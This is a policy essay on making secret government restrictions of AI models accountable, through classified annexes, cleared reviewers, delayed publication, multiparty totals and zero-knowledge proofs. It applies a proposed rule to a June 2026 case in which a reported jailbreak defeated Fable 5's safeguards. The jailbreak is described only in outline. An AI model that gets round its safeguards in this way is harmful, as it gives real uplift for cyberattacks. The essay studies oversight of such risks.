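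| Independent reviewer with a clearance | The reviewer's conclusions | The secret file | The reviewer loses access, independence or the job |
| Expiry date | When a restriction or a secret should end | The details until that date | Officials forget the date or renew out of habit |
| Delayed publication | The full decision, at a later date | Details that are dangerous only for a while | Publication comes too late to help anyone |

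A rule should limit what officials can put in a secret annex. The nuclear regulation does this well by allowing its secret documents only to fill in details within the limits of the public text. An AI rule could add that the public text prevails whenever the two conflict. Britain's Home Office lost in *Lumba* because it had followed a secret policy that contradicted its published one.

There are so few frontier developers that even statistics could reveal which models were restricted. If officials reviewed two models in a quarter and restricted one, people in the industry could probably guess which. Sometimes that doesn't matter, since customers notice when a model disappears. It matters more when the developer hasn't announced the model, so officials could report those cases once a year.

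Several organisations can also calculate a total without revealing their individual figures to anyone. Suppose three developers want to publish the total number of times officials have asked them to delay a model, but none wants to annoy officials by publishing its own number. Their numbers are 2, 0 and 1. Each developer splits its number into three random parts and gives one part to each of three separate organisations.

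| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Organisation 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer A | 7 | −9 | 4 | 2 |
| Developer B | 3 | 5 | −8 | 0 |
| Developer C | −6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | −2 | 1 | 3 |

Each organisation publishes only its own total, and the three totals add up to 3. As long as the organisations don't pool what they receive, none of them learns any developer's number. Real systems use much larger random numbers. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system like this that would let hundreds of American judges report how often they approve secret surveillance without exposing individual cases.

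The same paper gives an example of expiry dates failing. Judges often seal surveillance orders for a limited time so that suspects don't find out about them. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, found that courts forget many of these orders, and the secrecy becomes permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order, stating the kind of data, the suspected crime, how long the order is sealed, and why. Outsiders could then ask for the order once that time had passed. An AI restriction could have a similar cover sheet.

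A reviewer with a clearance can read the secret evidence, which the public couldn't do in the nuclear case. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency whose members see classified files, reviewed the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In January 2014 it reported that it couldn't identify a single threat to the United States where the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. But in January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left too few for it to function fully. A reviewer of AI restrictions would need protection against dismissal.

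The reviewer would also need a right to see the models. The Council on Foreign Relations article on an AI regulator points out that outside evaluators now get access only if the company agrees, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. It also warns that a body holding so many security secrets could turn into a branch of the intelligence agencies.

Delayed publication works best when officials tie it to an event. If a decision concerns a jailbreak, the rule could require officials to publish the decision 90 days after the developer fixes the problem. The rule should also set a final date for publication, because otherwise officials could keep the decision secret by never declaring the problem fixed.

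### Proving that officials followed a secret rule

Even with an annex and a reviewer, the public has to trust that officials applied the secret criteria and didn't rewrite them afterwards. Cryptography can replace some of that trust. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposes a system that lets anyone check that secret records comply with secret rules and prevents officials from backdating a record. Frankle and colleagues built and tested parts of a related system for court orders.

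Suppose the NSA has a secret threshold T = 70, and a model is covered if its score s is at least T. The NSA tests a model that scores s = 72. Officials could prove in five steps that they treated it correctly.

1. **Commit to the rule.** Before any test, officials choose a long random number r, calculate c = Com(T, r) and publish c, which looks like a meaningless string of characters. Com is a public formula that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out T from c, and officials can't later open c to show a different threshold.
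2. **Commit to the evidence.** After the test, they choose another random number q and publish e = Com(s, q).
3. **Announce the decision.** They publish d = "covered".
4. **Prove it.** They publish a short piece of data, π, which proves that some T, r, s and q exist for which c = Com(T, r), e = Com(s, q) and s ≥ T.
5. **Let others check.** Anyone can run a public program, Verify(c, e, d, π), which accepts or rejects the proof.

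The random numbers keep T secret. If officials published Com(T) alone, anyone could find T by applying the formula to every whole number from 0 to 100 and checking which result matched.

This kind of proof is called a zero-knowledge proof. An honest official can always produce one that passes, while a dishonest official has practically no chance of producing one that passes for a false statement. The proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. In Frankle and colleagues' general notation, x is the public information, here (c, e, d), and w is the secret, here (T, r, s, q). R is the list of conditions that x and w must satisfy together. The proof shows that some w exists with (x, w) ∈ R, without revealing w.

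Suppose an official wants to favour the company whose model scored 72 by announcing that the model isn't covered. The official would have to prove that s < T, which is false for the committed values, so the program would reject any proof.

A developer that submits several models could still work out roughly where the threshold is. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the developer learns it from the decisions, not from the proofs.

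In the system that Frankle and colleagues designed for courts, a judge posts a commitment to each secret order in a public log that nobody can edit, along with the date when the secrecy ends. The police then post a commitment to their request for data and prove that it matches what the judge approved, for example that both name the same email address. The company does the same for the data it hands over. Frankle and colleagues found that the system could handle the whole federal judiciary, about 900 judges.

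### What the proofs cannot show

The main limit of such a proof is that it can show that officials applied a rule consistently, but not that the rule is a good one. If the secret rule were "restrict any developer that has criticised the president", officials could commit to it, apply it to every developer and publish a valid proof each time.

Officials can reduce this problem by publishing the form of the rule and hiding only the threshold. If everyone knows that the rule is "covered if s ≥ T", the proof also shows that only the score counted. Goldwasser and Park's system can hide an entire rule, but for AI restrictions that would give up most of the benefit, so the cryptography works best alongside published criteria.

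Vague criteria are a separate obstacle. A computer can check whether 72 is at least 70, but it can't check whether a model poses a "national security risk". Officials could rewrite the condition as "the NSA director has signed a finding of national security risk", but the proof would then show only that the director had signed the finding, not that the finding was correct.

A proof is also only as accurate as the data officials put into it. The NSA could record a score of 60 for a model that scored 72. Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone can't guarantee that a log matches real events. In their system the police and a company check each other to some extent, but if the two collude they can post false records or none at all. Frankle and colleagues then rely on a judge to notice the false or missing records when the data is used as evidence in a trial. An AI restriction may never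 reach a trial, and a developer has no reason to report a score that is too low.

Officials could also cheat by committing to several thresholds on the same day and later using whichever suits them. To prevent this, the rule would have to allow only one numbered commitment at a time. Officials could keep a phone call out of any log by not recording it.

Full proofs are therefore probably worth the trouble only for a numerical threshold. Commitments alone take little effort, and officials could use them for the whole annex. If the White House had published a commitment to its seven-page framework on 31 July, anyone who later got a copy could check that nobody had changed the text. Officials would need to commit to each paragraph separately for people to be able to check a redacted copy too.

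### A model rule for AI access restrictions

The rule below applies to both orders and requests. The right-hand column shows what goes in the classified annex. The annex can only supply details for the published criteria and can't add new criteria. Each version has a numbered public commitment and expires after a year.

| Part | Public text | Classified annex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A model exceeds a published figure for training compute, or someone credibly reports a dangerous ability or flaw in a model of any size | The cyber score at which a model becomes covered |
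| Risk categories | Serious cyberattacks; biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; escape from human control. Officials may act on an unlisted danger once, for up to 14 days | Specific techniques and targets that officials test for |
| Evidence standard | Repeatable tests show that the model, with its safeguards on, gives much more help with serious harm than anything already available to the public. In an emergency, credible evidence of this is enough for the first five days | Test items, intelligence reports, and jailbreaks until the developer fixes them |
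| Decision-maker | The Commerce Secretary signs, after a written finding by government testers. An independent reviewer with a clearance can overrule him | Names of testers and analysts |
| Time limits | Routine review ends after 30 days, and the developer may then release the model. An emergency order lasts 14 days, renewable once. A request that lasts more than a week counts as an order | Nothing |
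| Partner eligibility | The applicant runs or maintains critical systems above a stated size, has passed a recent security audit and isn't under the control of a listed government | Partners' names until general release |
| Reasons | The developer gets the criterion, the unclassified evidence, a summary of the rest and the conditions for lifting the order. The public gets a short notice within a day. A rejected partner learns which criterion it failed | Sources and methods |
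| Reporting | Quarterly totals of models reviewed, cleared and restricted, requests made, partners accepted and rejected, and decisions overruled. Full decisions appear 90 days after a fix, or after a year at the latest | A breakdown by model, for the congressional intelligence committees |

The evidence standard compares a jailbroken model with other models, as Anthropic did in June, instead of judging it by its own power. Every new release raises the level of help that counts as already available, so officials might gradually accept more dangerous models. They could slow this by comparing new models with a list that they update only once a year. Others might reasonably prefer an absolute limit.

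Some of this needs an act of Congress. Under the current executive order, officials can't require developers to report their models. Only Congress could reliably stop a future Commerce Secretary from avoiding the whole rule by sending an export-control letter on other grounds. The administration could adopt most of the rest itself, including the criteria for partners, the public notices and the quarterly totals.

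### The June 2026 restriction under the model rule

Amazon's report of a jailbreak would have triggered the rule on Thursday 11 June. To restrict Fable the next day, Howard Lutnick would have had to publish a notice along these lines:

> Fable 5 is unavailable to all users until 26 June. It is restricted under the risk category "serious cyberattacks" because a technique defeats its safeguards, and it then appears to give much more help with attacks than other public models do. This is an emergency order because the model is already on sale.

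He would have had trouble with several parts of the model rule. His actual letter restricted only foreigners, but the rule would have required him to say openly that Americans would lose access too.

The reason he gave, that the models might reach foreign military intelligence, isn't a risk category in the model rule. Depending on the facts, it might be a reason to cut off a particular customer.

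The restriction on Mythos 5 would have been especially hard to justify because the jailbreak bypassed Fable's safeguards. Lutnick would have needed separate evidence about Mythos, and he has never published any.

Under the emergency timetable described earlier, Anthropic would have received the evidence on Fable by Saturday 13 June and could have replied on Monday. The reviewer would have decided on Wednesday 17 June. Anthropic could have presented its comparison with weaker models, which it published only later. If the reviewer's engineers had got the same result, the order would have failed the evidence standard, and Fable would have returned about two weeks earlier than it did.

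The government might also have won. Its testers judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate, and they may have known of a prompt that got Fable to do something other models couldn't. If they did, the reviewer would have kept the order in force, and with one renewal it could have lasted until 10 July, ten days longer than the real controls. Even then, the two sides would have been arguing about tests that both could run.

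The annex would have held the jailbreak prompts, any intelligence about foreign customers and the names of the organisations that regained Mythos on 26 June. The 90-day period would have begun once Anthropic had installed its new filter and brought Fable back on 1 July, so the full decision would have come out by the end of September.

The model rule would have changed OpenAI's case more. Lutnick's call to Sam Altman would have counted as a request, so officials would have had to record it and include it in their quarterly totals. The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol began on 26 June, so by 3 July the request would have become an order that needed evidence. Fable was back on sale by then, so officials would have had to show that Sol gave much more help with attacks than Fable did. An anonymous remark about "Mythos-like" abilities wouldn't have been enough. A water company that wasn't among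 the approved customers could have read the criteria and applied.
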